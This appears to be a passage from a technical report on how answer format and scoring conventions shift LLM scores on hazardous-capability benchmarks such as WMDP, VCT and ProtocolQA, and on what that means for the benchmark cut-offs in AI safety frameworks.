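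Some of these models answer lettered questions almost entirely by position. These are accuracies on HaluEval before compression, in percent.

| | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 97.5 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.8 | 80.2 | 54.5 |

The models average 49.0% and 49.5% over the two orders, about what guessing would give. An evaluator who used only the released order would conclude that the smaller model had nearly mastered the test.

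4-bit compression significantly changed how often all eight models chose the first option. The rate rose in five models and fell in three, by as much as 11.0 points, so the preference was not fixed and could affect the original and compressed versions differently. The changes could be much larger on single question sets. On ARC-Easy, SmolLM2-360M's rate rose by 59.5 points.

The released version of TruthfulQA always lists the correct answer first, so any change in a model's preference for the first position directly affects its score. Compression had a significant effect on TruthfulQA results in 10 of 32 tests with lettered scoring and in none of 48 with cloze scoring. Abbas and colleagues attribute most of the effects under lettered scoring to answer position.

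Larger models have position preferences too. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 versions of open models, some with as many as 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once in every position. If a model sticks to the same option throughout, its answers land once on each letter. Only questions where the model changes its mind can make the overall spread of letters uneven. This leads to an exact identity:

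$$\text{SD of letter shares, all questions} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD of letter shares, flipping questions}$$

SD is the standard deviation, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. Suppose one model flips on 40% of four-option questions and answers A on 40% of those, while another flips on only 10% but answers A on 85% of those. If the rest of their answers to those questions are split equally among B, C and D, both models answer A 31% of the time overall, and they would appear equally biased on a test that uses only that total.

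The two factors behave differently as models improve. The flip rate fell almost consistently as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this is arithmetic, because a question that flips must be answered wrongly in at least one order. With *K* options and average accuracy *A*, the flip rate can't exceed *K*(1 − *A*). On four-option questions, that limit is 20% at 95% accuracy, but at 65% accuracy the formula gives 140%, so it sets no limit. Accuracy also can't differ between any two rotations by more than the flip rate. Position effects, like other format effects, should therefore be small when accuracy is near 100% but can still matter when it is in the middle of the range.

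The lean toward particular letters was specific to each model and depended only weakly on accuracy, so a correction estimated on one model may not suit another. Ok and colleagues compared two ways of correcting each model separately, dividing out its letter preference and combining its results for each order of the options with those for the reverse order. Both roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the position of the correct answer. Dividing out the preference left almost as many flips as before, while combining orders removed about a third of them, partly because the model settled on the same wrong option in both orders.

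The position of the options can't fully explain why cloze and lettered scoring disagree after compression. Abbas and colleagues rescored HaluEval, ARC-Easy and BBQ, the test of social bias, with the options in every rotation. The changes in lettered scores still correlated with the changes in cloze scores at only 0.13, and differed significantly from them in 14 of 64 comparisons. Some other difference between the formats must contribute, possibly the matching of answers to letters or the wording effects that influence cloze scores, but the study didn't separate these.

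All eight models are far smaller than the ones that safety frameworks cover, and several scored at chance in the lettered format. Abbas and colleagues say they can't tell whether the effects shrink as models get larger. The results are good evidence that a format shift can depend on what someone has done to a model, but they don't show how large the problem is for a strong model.

### Filtering hazardous biology from the training data

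A study of somewhat larger models found a similar disagreement on a test built for safety research. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether leaving hazardous biology out of a model's training data would stop the model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the original data and some on filtered versions. They wanted a safeguard that would still work if outsiders downloaded the model and retrained it.

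The simplest filter, called "strong", removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. This cut about 8% of documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. Other versions passed flagged documents to a classifier, which restored some of them.

The researchers then tested the models' knowledge with two overlapping sets of WMDP biology questions. The 868 lettered questions exclude many that models can answer from the options alone, and the 1,076 cloze questions exclude those that make sense only with the options. Guessing gives 25% on both. The "share removed" columns show how much of the unfiltered model's score above 25% disappeared.

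| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Lettered | Share removed | Cloze | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | – | 36.34% | – |
| List | List | 35.37% | 42% | 24.44% | 105% |
| List | List and classifier | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 84% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 43% | 25.74% | 93% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.75% | 35% | 25.19% | 98% |

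For the strong filter, in the second row, the calculation is:

$$\frac{42.97 - 35.37}{42.97 - 25} \approx 0.42 \qquad\qquad \frac{36.34 - 24.44}{36.34 - 25} \approx 1.05$$

By lettered scoring, the filtered model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing. By cloze scoring, it kept none. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the four scores are treated as independent, the standard errors of the two shares are about 11 and 12 percentage points. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different lettered scores, 43.20% and 34.68%, which would raise the 42% to 47%.)

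Neither figure measures knowledge directly. The lettered score may partly reflect skill at picking likely options, because the question set excludes only questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. If such shortcuts could earn 35%, the filtered model might know nothing. It may instead know enough to recognize a correct answer but not enough to make that answer the most probable continuation. Under cloze scoring, the 25% baseline is also approximate, because a model that knows nothing can still favor answers by their length or wording.

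Which safeguard worked better also depended on the question format. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity. Models with circuit breaking scored lower than filtered models on the lettered questions but higher on the cloze questions. Similarly, when the researchers attacked the models by altering their internal activity, a version of circuit breaking with added adversarial training held up better on lettered questions, and filtering held up better on cloze questions.

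This reversal is a bigger problem for a cut-off than the gap between 42% and 105%. A fixed conversion between formats could explain that gap, for example if an ignorant model scored 35% by letter and 24% by cloze. But no conversion in which a higher cloze score means a higher lettered score can rank filtering ahead in one format and behind in the other. The filtered versions in the table also change order, with the lowest lettered score and the highest cloze score belonging to the same version, but those differences are small enough to be chance.

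Another experiment in the paper suggests a reason for the reversal. O'Brien and colleagues gave models a passage containing the answer before each question. Filtered models used the passage well, while models with circuit breaking often failed to. A lettered prompt also contains the correct answer, listed among the options. Circuit breaking may therefore interfere with reading the options as well as with recalling facts, which would lower lettered scores more than cloze scores. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

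### Whether the filtered models were just unused to the format

Filtering could have lowered the lettered scores without removing knowledge, if the deleted documents included many exam-style questions. The filtered model would then have a lower *s* in the measurement model, and part of the measured drop would be a loss of test-taking skill.

O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training two of their models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after removing any that contained terms from the list. If the filtered model had lacked practice, it should have gained more than the unfiltered one.

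| | Before practice | After practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | 2.07 |
| Filtered | 33.87% | 35.83% | 1.96 |

The gains were almost equal, and the gap between the models stayed at just under ten points. The researchers concluded that the filtered model's lower score most likely reflected a real lack of knowledge. They suggested that both models had already seen enough multiple-choice questions in the instructions used in the final training stage.

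This is good evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause of the drop in lettered scores. But the check was narrower than the main comparison. It used the version with a classifier in the final stage instead of the strong filter, and it tested only the lettered format, so it can't explain why the loss was more complete under cloze scoring.

The two formats are also harder to compare because they use different question sets. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so at least 671 must be in both sets, but hundreds are in only one. Filtering might have had a larger effect on the questions found only in the cloze set. Scoring the shared questions in both formats would separate the effect of format from that of question selection, and anyone could do this because the models are public.

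The models are also weaker than other open models of similar size. The researchers skipped formal instruction tuning, although the final training stage included some instruction data, and they stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full biology test. A stronger model might show a different gap between formats, but the study doesn't indicate whether the gap would be larger or smaller.

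### Unlearning and written answers

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training, a process called unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP, using both lettered choices and written answers. A separate model checked whether each written answer implied the reference answer.

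Two of the methods looked about equally successful when the model answered by choosing a letter. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from its original responses to hazardous text, left the model with 28% accuracy. Representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activity on such text in a random direction, left it with 27%. But when the model wrote out its answers, 2% matched the reference after NPO and 16% after RMU, compared with 70% for the original model. Two other judging models gave a similar pattern, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the difference.

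The NPO model often wrote meaningless text, and it scored 46% on MMLU, where the RMU model scored 60%. A model that can't write a sensible reply will fail a written test whatever it knows, so written answers alone could make NPO seem to have removed more knowledge than RMU. Fan and colleagues also found that NPO had pushed the scores for all four answer letters down to similarly low values, while RMU had mainly changed their order. Written answers avoid the problem of matching answers to letters, but they introduce a different error when a safeguard damages the model's ability to write.

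Compressing the unlearned models changed their lettered WMDP scores by at most one point. The same study found much larger changes on MUSE Books, a test of what a model remembers from particular books. With 4-bit compression, the NPO model's score on material it was supposed to have forgotten rose from 2 to 30, while the RMU model's fell from 24 to 8. The two tests differ in content and preparation as well as in scoring, so answer format may not explain why the changes were larger on MUSE. But the two models' MUSE scores moved in opposite directions, which is further evidence that the effect of compression depends on a model's earlier training.

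In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) also reached different conclusions about unlearning depending on whether they compared the probabilities of letters, compared the probabilities of answer texts, or had the model write its answer. They argue that a model hasn't unlearned something if it can still produce it in another format, and recommend reporting results for each format separately. For a claim that dangerous knowledge is gone, separate results are safer than converting one score into another, provided the evaluator also checks that the model can still answer harmless questions in every format.

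## How much do safety frameworks let a benchmark score decide?

When changing the answer format shifts scores by different amounts for different models, a cut-off score becomes unreliable, but this matters in practice only if someone acts on the cut-off. Many developers say that no single score determines whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues, for example, describe OpenAI's judgment about releasing a model as a "holistic process" that draws on test results, available safeguards and analysis of how people might cause harm.

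### The case for judging all the evidence

Benchmark scores are only loosely related to real danger, so a fixed cut-off can look more precise than it is. People who weigh all the evidence can discount a test they know is sensitive to format, which a mechanical rule can't do. They can also compare the score with trials of how much a model helps people and with experts' attempts to misuse it. Combining tests also reduces the effect of a format change. If ten tests count equally and a new format raises one score by 20 points, the average rises by only 2. Without a published cut-off, developers also have no number to tune a model toward.

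Anthropic says in its current policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. In its framework, as quoted by METR, Microsoft prefers thresholds in words because they offer "important flexibility" across models and contexts.

This protects well against an error in one test, but less well if many of the tests share a format, because the same error can then affect all of them. This approach also makes decisions hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 frameworks and found that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word.

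### Cut-offs written as numbers

Few safety frameworks tie action to a benchmark score. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 frameworks on whether they set quantitative risk thresholds, and 8 scored 10% or less. In METR's comparison, xAI and Magic stood out for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 came closest to letting scores decide. It called safeguards adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". The table shows its example values for misuse.

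| Test | Format | Example cut-off | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | choose all the correct statements | 15% | 22.1% for experts, 35.4% for the best model |
| WMDP-Bio | multiple choice | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA (repairing lab protocols) | multiple choice | 50% | 79% for experts |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in lab protocols) | unclear | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
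| Cybench (hacking challenges) | practical tasks | 30% | 35% for a leading model, with ten attempts |
| WMDP-Cyber | multiple choice | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

These values were only examples, since the draft gave each cut-off as "X%" and left the real numbers to a later version. They were also meant for a model with its safeguards in place, which could score low by refusing to answer as well as by not knowing the answer. That probably explains why every example is below the reference score. GPT-4 had already scored 17 points above the WMDP-Bio value.

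The scoring method matters even more when the model being tested has safeguards. If the model writes its reply, a refusal gets no marks. If a program compares the probabilities of the four letters, it records a choice even when the model would have refused. The draft doesn't say which method applies. It lists circuit breaking as a possible safeguard. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking looked better than data filtering on lettered questions and worse on cloze questions.

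The draft also describes BioLP-bench as open-ended in the text but multiple-choice in the table. A 20% cut-off is about half the expert score if the test is open-ended, but below the 25% expected from random guessing if each question has four options.

The later versions moved away from capability scores:

- xAI (2025) replaced the examples in August with two criteria. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench stayed on the list of tests, but without cut-offs.
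- xAI (2025) kept the same two criteria in December.
- xAI (2026) names no benchmarks and gives no numerical cut-offs in the version that took effect in June. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

An answer rate measures how often a model complies, not how much it knows, so after August 2025 no stated cut-off depended on a WMDP score. The answer rate still depends on scoring, because someone has to decide which replies count as answers. For example, Abbas and colleagues' refusal counter missed replies with curly apostrophes.

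METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. It leaves the cut-offs for benchmark scores blank, including one for ProtocolQA, which it specifies as multiple-choice. It advises developers to set the cut-offs for hazardous abilities well below the scores of human experts and leading models. A model that reaches any cut-off must go through more thorough testing.

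Numerical cut-offs suit this purpose because a false alarm leads only to more tests. But a format that inflates the score on just one benchmark is enough to cause a false alarm. The template gives eight example benchmarks. If each had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 57%.

### Thresholds written in words

The largest developers describe dangerous abilities in terms of what a model could help someone do. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. It reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold, according to METR's compilation, if it could give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. OpenAI's higher "Critical" level covers abilities that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, according to *Updating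 our Preparedness Framework*. The test in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

Some of these frameworks contain numbers that aren't benchmark scores. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. OpenAI's equivalent includes making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The European Code of Practice requires "measurable" risk tiers based on what models can do, but the requirement doesn't mention benchmark scores.

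Recent decisions show how much judgment these thresholds require. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but said ruling out that threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities the night before announcing it, based partly on results from the previous few days.

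Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that this second judgment depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. A different format for one multiple-choice test would probably not have changed that judgment, though the published wording doesn't show how much weight each kind of evidence carried.

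### How much of the evidence shares a format

The argument that developers weigh all the evidence is strongest when the tests are varied. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the biological-risk tests in leading developers' latest documentation. They separated automatically graded closed-ended questions from other evidence, such as written answers graded by people and trials of how much a model helps participants.

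| Developer and model | Closed-ended tests | All tests | Share | Effect on an equal-weight average if every closed-ended score rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 10 | 40% | +4 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 4 | 50% | +5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 | 80% | +8 |

The last column is only an illustration, since developers don't average their tests this way. The shares also depend on what counts as one test. Ho and Berg treated four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions that includes ProtocolQA, as one test. Counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 of 13.

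Shared errors matter even if nobody calculates an average. In the earlier invented example, passing a test in one format multiplied the odds that a model was dangerous by 1.6. Four independent passes would multiply them by about 6.6. But if the model passed all four tests by the same option-only shortcut, the four passes might provide little more evidence than one. A group that treated them as independent evidence would then be too confident that the model was dangerous.

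Evidence in other formats also has problems. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. It set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times the 25% scored by people with only internet access. Ho and Berg point out that this implies a score of 125%, and Anthropic didn't state in the documentation whether the scale went above 100%.

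Ho and Berg conclude that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they consider Anthropic "largely justified" in adding its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the tests could not rule out the danger. They note that skeptics' main objections concern hands-on skill and access to laboratories, which a question set barely tests in any format.

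This is a reasonable defense of the decision, but it doesn't show that the scores were accurate. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger may make the same decision if a score is inflated, but not if it is artificially low.

### What an expert baseline represents

Frameworks without numerical cut-offs often still rely on comparing models with experts. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not set clear risk thresholds for individual tests, so readers have little besides expert performance to compare a score with. These are the main published expert baselines.

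| Test | Format | Expert score | What the score represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | choose all the correct statements | 22.1% | average virologist, on questions in their own specialty |
| ProtocolQA, original | multiple choice | 79% | human experts |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's version | short written answer, graded by GPT-4o | 54% | 80th percentile of experts |
| OpenAI's test of unwritten know-how | multiple choice | 80% | the experts' most common answer |
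| OpenAI's long-form biology questions | long written answer, graded by a model with a rubric | about 20% | approximate expert score |
| BioLP-bench | written answer | 38.4% | average expert |

The last column matters as much as the format. Suppose five experts each answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Their most common answer would be right about 81% of the time, if ties are broken at random. A model that scored 75% would be well above each expert but below their consensus.

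A percentile has a different weakness, in that it can depend on very few people's scores. Wallace and colleagues introduced TroubleshootingBench, which asks for short written answers about faults in laboratory work, and set an "indicator threshold" at the 80th percentile of 12 experts, close to the third-best score. Each expert answered 52 questions, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

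### All-or-nothing marking

VCT shows how much the marking rule can change a score. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and none of the incorrect ones. Suppose a question has *k* statements and a model judges each correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

$$\text{all-or-nothing score} = p^k, \qquad \text{partial-credit score} = p$$

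A model that is right on each of five statements 80% of the time scores 33% (0.8⁵) under all-or-nothing marking and 80% if each right answer earns a fifth of a point.

| Partial-credit score | All-or-nothing score with five statements |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

All-or-nothing marking nearly eliminates credit for guessing, but it magnifies small differences in accuracy. When a model judges about 80% of statements correctly, one more percentage point of accuracy raises its total score by about two points, and at about 90% it raises the score by more than three.

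The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If a model gets every statement right on 80% of the questions and every statement wrong on the rest, both scores are 80%. If it makes exactly one mistake on every question, partial credit still gives it 80%, but all-or-nothing marking gives it zero. Converting one score into the other therefore requires information about how the mistakes cluster.

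A model's score can be compared with an expert baseline only if both were marked by the same rule. A model that guessed at random on each statement would average 50% with partial credit, more than double the virologists' 22.1%. Under the all-or-nothing marking used for the experts, it would average about 3% on questions with five statements.

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that developed VCT, recommends the version with several correct statements and used it to test the experts. VCT also comes as a single-answer multiple-choice test and as a written test graded with a rubric, and Ho and Berg note that models scored higher on both. Removing the answer options therefore doesn't always make a test harder, and a model's written VCT score shouldn't be compared with the experts' 22.1%.

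### ProtocolQA in two formats

ProtocolQA is a rare benchmark whose expert baselines can be compared across answer formats. The research organization FutureHouse made the original multiple-choice questions by introducing errors into published laboratory protocols and asking how to fix them. OpenAI later asked for short written answers instead and used GPT-4o to grade them. It also blocked models from visiting websites where they could find the original protocols.

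In the multiple-choice version, experts scored 79%. METR's template lists 57.4% for GPT-4o and 73.1% for o1-preview, both from a majority vote over 32 attempts. The 81% quoted earlier for the final o1-preview is above the expert baseline, and the template doesn't explain the difference. A developer using that baseline as a cut-off could have placed the same model above or below it, depending on which score they used.

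In the written version, the expert baseline is 54%, and even Wallace and colleagues' retrained version of gpt-oss, a 2025 model, fell "far short" of the experts. In the other format, a 2024 model was already close to the experts or slightly ahead of them.

The two comparisons involve different models, and probably different experts, so they don't isolate the effect of format. Guessing can explain only part of the 25-point drop in the expert baseline, from 79% to 54%. If the questions had four options, experts who knew about 72% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 79%. The 54% is the score of an unusually good expert, so the typical expert in that group scored lower. Most of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of finding a fix without suggestions, differences between the groups of experts, and strict grading.

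Neither version closely matches the danger that concerns safety testers. Ho and Berg point out that the errors are artificial and that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. Changing the format makes the test a better measure of unaided troubleshooting, but it doesn't fix this mismatch.

### When the same format cancels a shift

Testing people and models in the same format cancels only the shift they share. Let *M* be the model's score, *E* the experts' score, and *s*_M and *s*_E the changes when the format changes. The new gap is:

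$$(M + s_M) - (E + s_E) = (M - E) + (s_M - s_E)$$

The verdict changes whenever the difference between the shifts is larger than the original gap and in the opposite direction.

In the ProtocolQA baselines, experts score 79% with multiple-choice options and 54% without them. Suppose a model scores 81% with the options. If it also loses 25 points when they are removed, it scores 56% and stays two points ahead of the experts. If it loses 35, it scores 46% and falls eight points behind. A 35-point loss is plausible, since Raman and colleagues measured similar gaps in large models on other benchmarks.

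A benchmark can also score people and models differently within a single format. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), biologists and AI agents wrote code for tasks such as operating a laboratory robot. The researchers corrected simple syntax errors in the biologists' code, such as wrong indentation, and adjusted the agents' scores for refusals. Both choices are sensible if the aim is to measure biological skill, but each affects only one side of the comparison.

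The obvious remedy is to test experts again whenever the format changes. Many developers could afford this. Liu and colleagues scored 34 submissions, which took the biologists 175 hours, and paid $200 per task, or about $7,000 in total. A precise baseline is harder to get, because with only 9 to 13 people per task, a few unusually strong or weak experts can move it by several points.

### What happens when tests saturate

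A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Developers sometimes use the word more loosely. Anthropic called VCT saturated in 2025 because models had passed the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's later documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 57.4% for that model, so VCT could still measure progress long after its expert baseline had stopped separating leading models. WMDP and LAB-Bench, by contrast, were largely saturated by mid-2025.

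Raising a cut-off that every new model exceeds helps only briefly, because as scores rise, more of the remaining lost marks come from faulty questions and grading errors. A harder test needs a new cut-off and a new expert baseline, and these may not last either. All eight agents that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks. Two got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs, while the biologists averaged 20%.

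A developer can also accept that its models have reached a threshold and turn to the next one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still includes VCT among the evaluations for Anthropic's lower biological threshold. Since Anthropic already judges that Mythos 5.1 has the abilities this threshold describes, a modest shift in VCT scores from a change of format is unlikely to change which safeguards apply. The higher threshold is still an open question, and MCNAIR reports that the most recent automated test for it dated from May 2026, several model releases earlier.

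Scoring conventions matter more for models that might still be below the lower threshold, including small models, many open models, and models trained on filtered data. For these models, a low score can be good evidence of safety, and a change of format could turn a clearly low score into a borderline one. METR's template is designed for developers whose models are in roughly this position. Its first examples of tests for hazardous abilities are ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, the two benchmarks whose formats have caused the most confusion.

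## When can a change of scoring move a model across a cut-off?

A change of scoring moves a model across a cut-off when the format shift points towards the cut-off and is larger than the model's distance from it. Let *S* be the model's expected score under the old scoring convention, *s* the format shift and *c* the cut-off, which stays where it is. The verdict changes when:

$$(S - c)\,(S + s - c) < 0$$

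A model that scores 70% against a cut-off of 65% falls below the cut-off if a change of scoring lowers its result by 6 points, but not if the drop is 4 points.

Sampling error makes the boundary less sharp, because the measured score depends partly on which questions are in the test. If *σ* is the standard error of the new score, the chance that it comes out above the cut-off is:

$$P(\text{above}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S + s - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

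A change of scoring can make a verdict unreliable even if it is too small to move the model's expected score across the cut-off. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a cut-off of 65%. A model with an expected score of 70% has a 0.7% chance of scoring below the cut-off. If a change of scoring lowers its expected score by 3 points, to 67%, that chance rises to 17%.

The same model's scores can be close to the cut-off on some tests and far from it on others. The table shows results from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), with the human baseline on each test standing in for a cut-off.

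| Test | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline | Shift that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 54 | 22 | down by more than 32 |
| WMDP-Bio | 91 | 61 | down by more than 30 |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 67 | 60 | down by more than 7 |
| ProtocolQA | 79 | 79 | almost any |
| FigQA (reading figures in biology papers) | 66 | 77 | up by more than 11 |

On ProtocolQA, the score on a single question could decide whether the model crosses the cut-off. On CloningScenarios, the card's text describes the model as below the human baseline, but its table shows the model seven points above it.

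Other results are so far from the comparison score that most changes of format wouldn't move a model across it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model scored between 48.3% and 61% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting with human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. A change of format would have to lower the weakest model's score by more than 17 points to bring it below that level. However, the experts answered only questions from their own specialties, so the 31% is a rough guide.

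### Counting the verdicts that change

Anyone who applies the same cut-off to many models also needs to know how many of them a new format would move across it. Millsap and Kwok (2004) developed a method for a similar problem with people, where an employer or clinic uses one cut-off for two groups but the test works differently in each. *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (Lai, Kwok and colleagues, 2017) explains the method and provides a program for it.

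The method compares each test-taker's score with the cut-off, and their latent ability with the level that the cut-off is supposed to represent. For a test of dangerous abilities, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Ability above the level | Ability below the level |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the cut-off | *A*: correct alarm | *B*: false alarm |
| Score below the cut-off | *D*: miss | *C*: correct all-clear |

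Four figures summarize the results:

$$\text{proportion selected} = A + B \qquad \text{success ratio} = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{A}{A+D} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{C}{C+B}$$

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears, and the success ratio is the share of alarms that are correct. The analyst calculates these measures once with the differences found between the groups and once as if measurement invariance held. The gap between the two sets of figures is the practical effect of those differences.

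That loss can be small even if several questions fail a test of invariance. In one of Lai and colleagues' invented examples, three of four questions have different intercepts in the two groups, but the differences nearly cancel out, so sensitivity in the disadvantaged group falls only from 63.8% to 62.7%.

In another example, one question has a much larger effect. Lai and colleagues used published estimates for a four-question scale that measures a lack of positive feelings in elderly Chinese and Dutch people. One question worked differently in the two countries. With a cut-off of 8 points, 45.6% of the Dutch people would be classed as having a serious lack of positive feelings, compared with 60.9% if that question had worked the same way in both countries. Lai and colleagues present these figures to illustrate their method, not as a finding about the scale.

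Researchers rarely do this analysis. Lai and colleagues found 79 articles that cited Millsap and Kwok and tested real data for invariance, but only one calculated how selection would change.

The method is simpler to apply to formats than to groups of people. Two groups usually differ in ability, so their sensitivities differ even when the test is perfectly invariant. When both formats are used on the same models, any change in the four figures comes from the scoring or from chance.

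### An invented case

Suppose models' abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model of ability *θ* has an expected score of 60 + 10*θ* under lettered scoring and 45 + 10*θ* under cloze scoring. The two methods have the same loading (10) but different intercepts (60 and 45), so there is metric invariance without scalar invariance. The cut-off is 65.

A model needs an ability of 0.5 to reach the cut-off under lettered scoring and 2.0 under cloze scoring. About 31% of models are above 0.5 and about 2% are above 2.0. If there is no measurement error, about 29% of all models reach the cut-off under lettered scoring but not under cloze scoring.

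Now add random error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score. The correlation between ability and score is then:

$$\rho = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

If the distributions are normal, this correlation and the positions of the two boundaries determine how often each of the four outcomes occurs. The table assumes that the developer set the cut-off for lettered scoring, so the cut-off is meant to mark an ability of 0.5. All figures are percentages.

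| | Lettered, cut-off 65 | Cloze, cut-off 65 | Cloze, cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 25.2 | 3.7 | 25.2 |
| False alarms | 7.6 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Correct all-clears | 61.6 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| Misses | 5.7 | 27.2 | 5.7 |
| Sensitivity | 82 | 12 | 82 |
| Success ratio | 77 | almost 100 | 77 |
| Specificity | 89 | almost 100 | 89 |

If the developer switches to cloze scoring and leaves the cut-off at 65, the test misses nearly nine in ten of the dangerous models. Two of the three measures of accuracy improve, because the few models that still reach the cut-off are almost all dangerous. A developer who checked only for false alarms would think the new format was better.

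The calculation assumes that the original cut-off was right. If an ability of 0.5 was the wrong cut-off, the method shows only how well the new format reproduces it.

### Moving the cut-off

The last column of the table shows the remedy, which is linking. The simplest version, linear linking, matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the mean. If the old format has mean *μ*_X and standard deviation *σ*_X, and the new one *μ*_Y and *σ*_Y, the new cut-off is:

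$$c_Y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(c_X - \mu_X)$$

In the invented case, this gives 45 + (65 − 60) = 50. All four outcomes return to their original sizes.

Linking worked perfectly there because every model lost exactly 15 points. Suppose instead that half of the models belong to a family that loses 10 points and half to a family that loses 20. The average loss is still 15, so the developer again sets the cloze cut-off at 50. Ignoring random error, these are the shares of models that the test would flag:

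| | Lettered, cut-off 65 | Cloze, cut-off 50 | Cloze, cut-off 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family that loses 10 points | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Family that loses 20 points | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| All models | 31% | 33% | 50% |

With a cut-off of 50, the total number of models flagged hardly changes, but about 17% of models are misclassified. Some harmless models in one family are flagged, while some dangerous models in the other are missed. Lowering the cut-off to 45 catches every dangerous model but also means flagging half of all models. No single cut-off classifies both families correctly.

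Each family could have its own cut-off, 55 for one and 45 for the other. But a developer can be sure how much a new model's score drops only by testing it in both formats. By then, the developer already has the lettered score to compare with the original cut-off.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, treat this as a basic limit on linking. A link between two versions of a test should be the same in every population of test-takers, but it may not be if the versions aren't close enough substitutes. They propose measuring this variation by the root-mean-square difference between the links for different groups. Here, each family's own cut-off is 5 points from the shared one, so the root-mean-square difference at that score is also 5 points.

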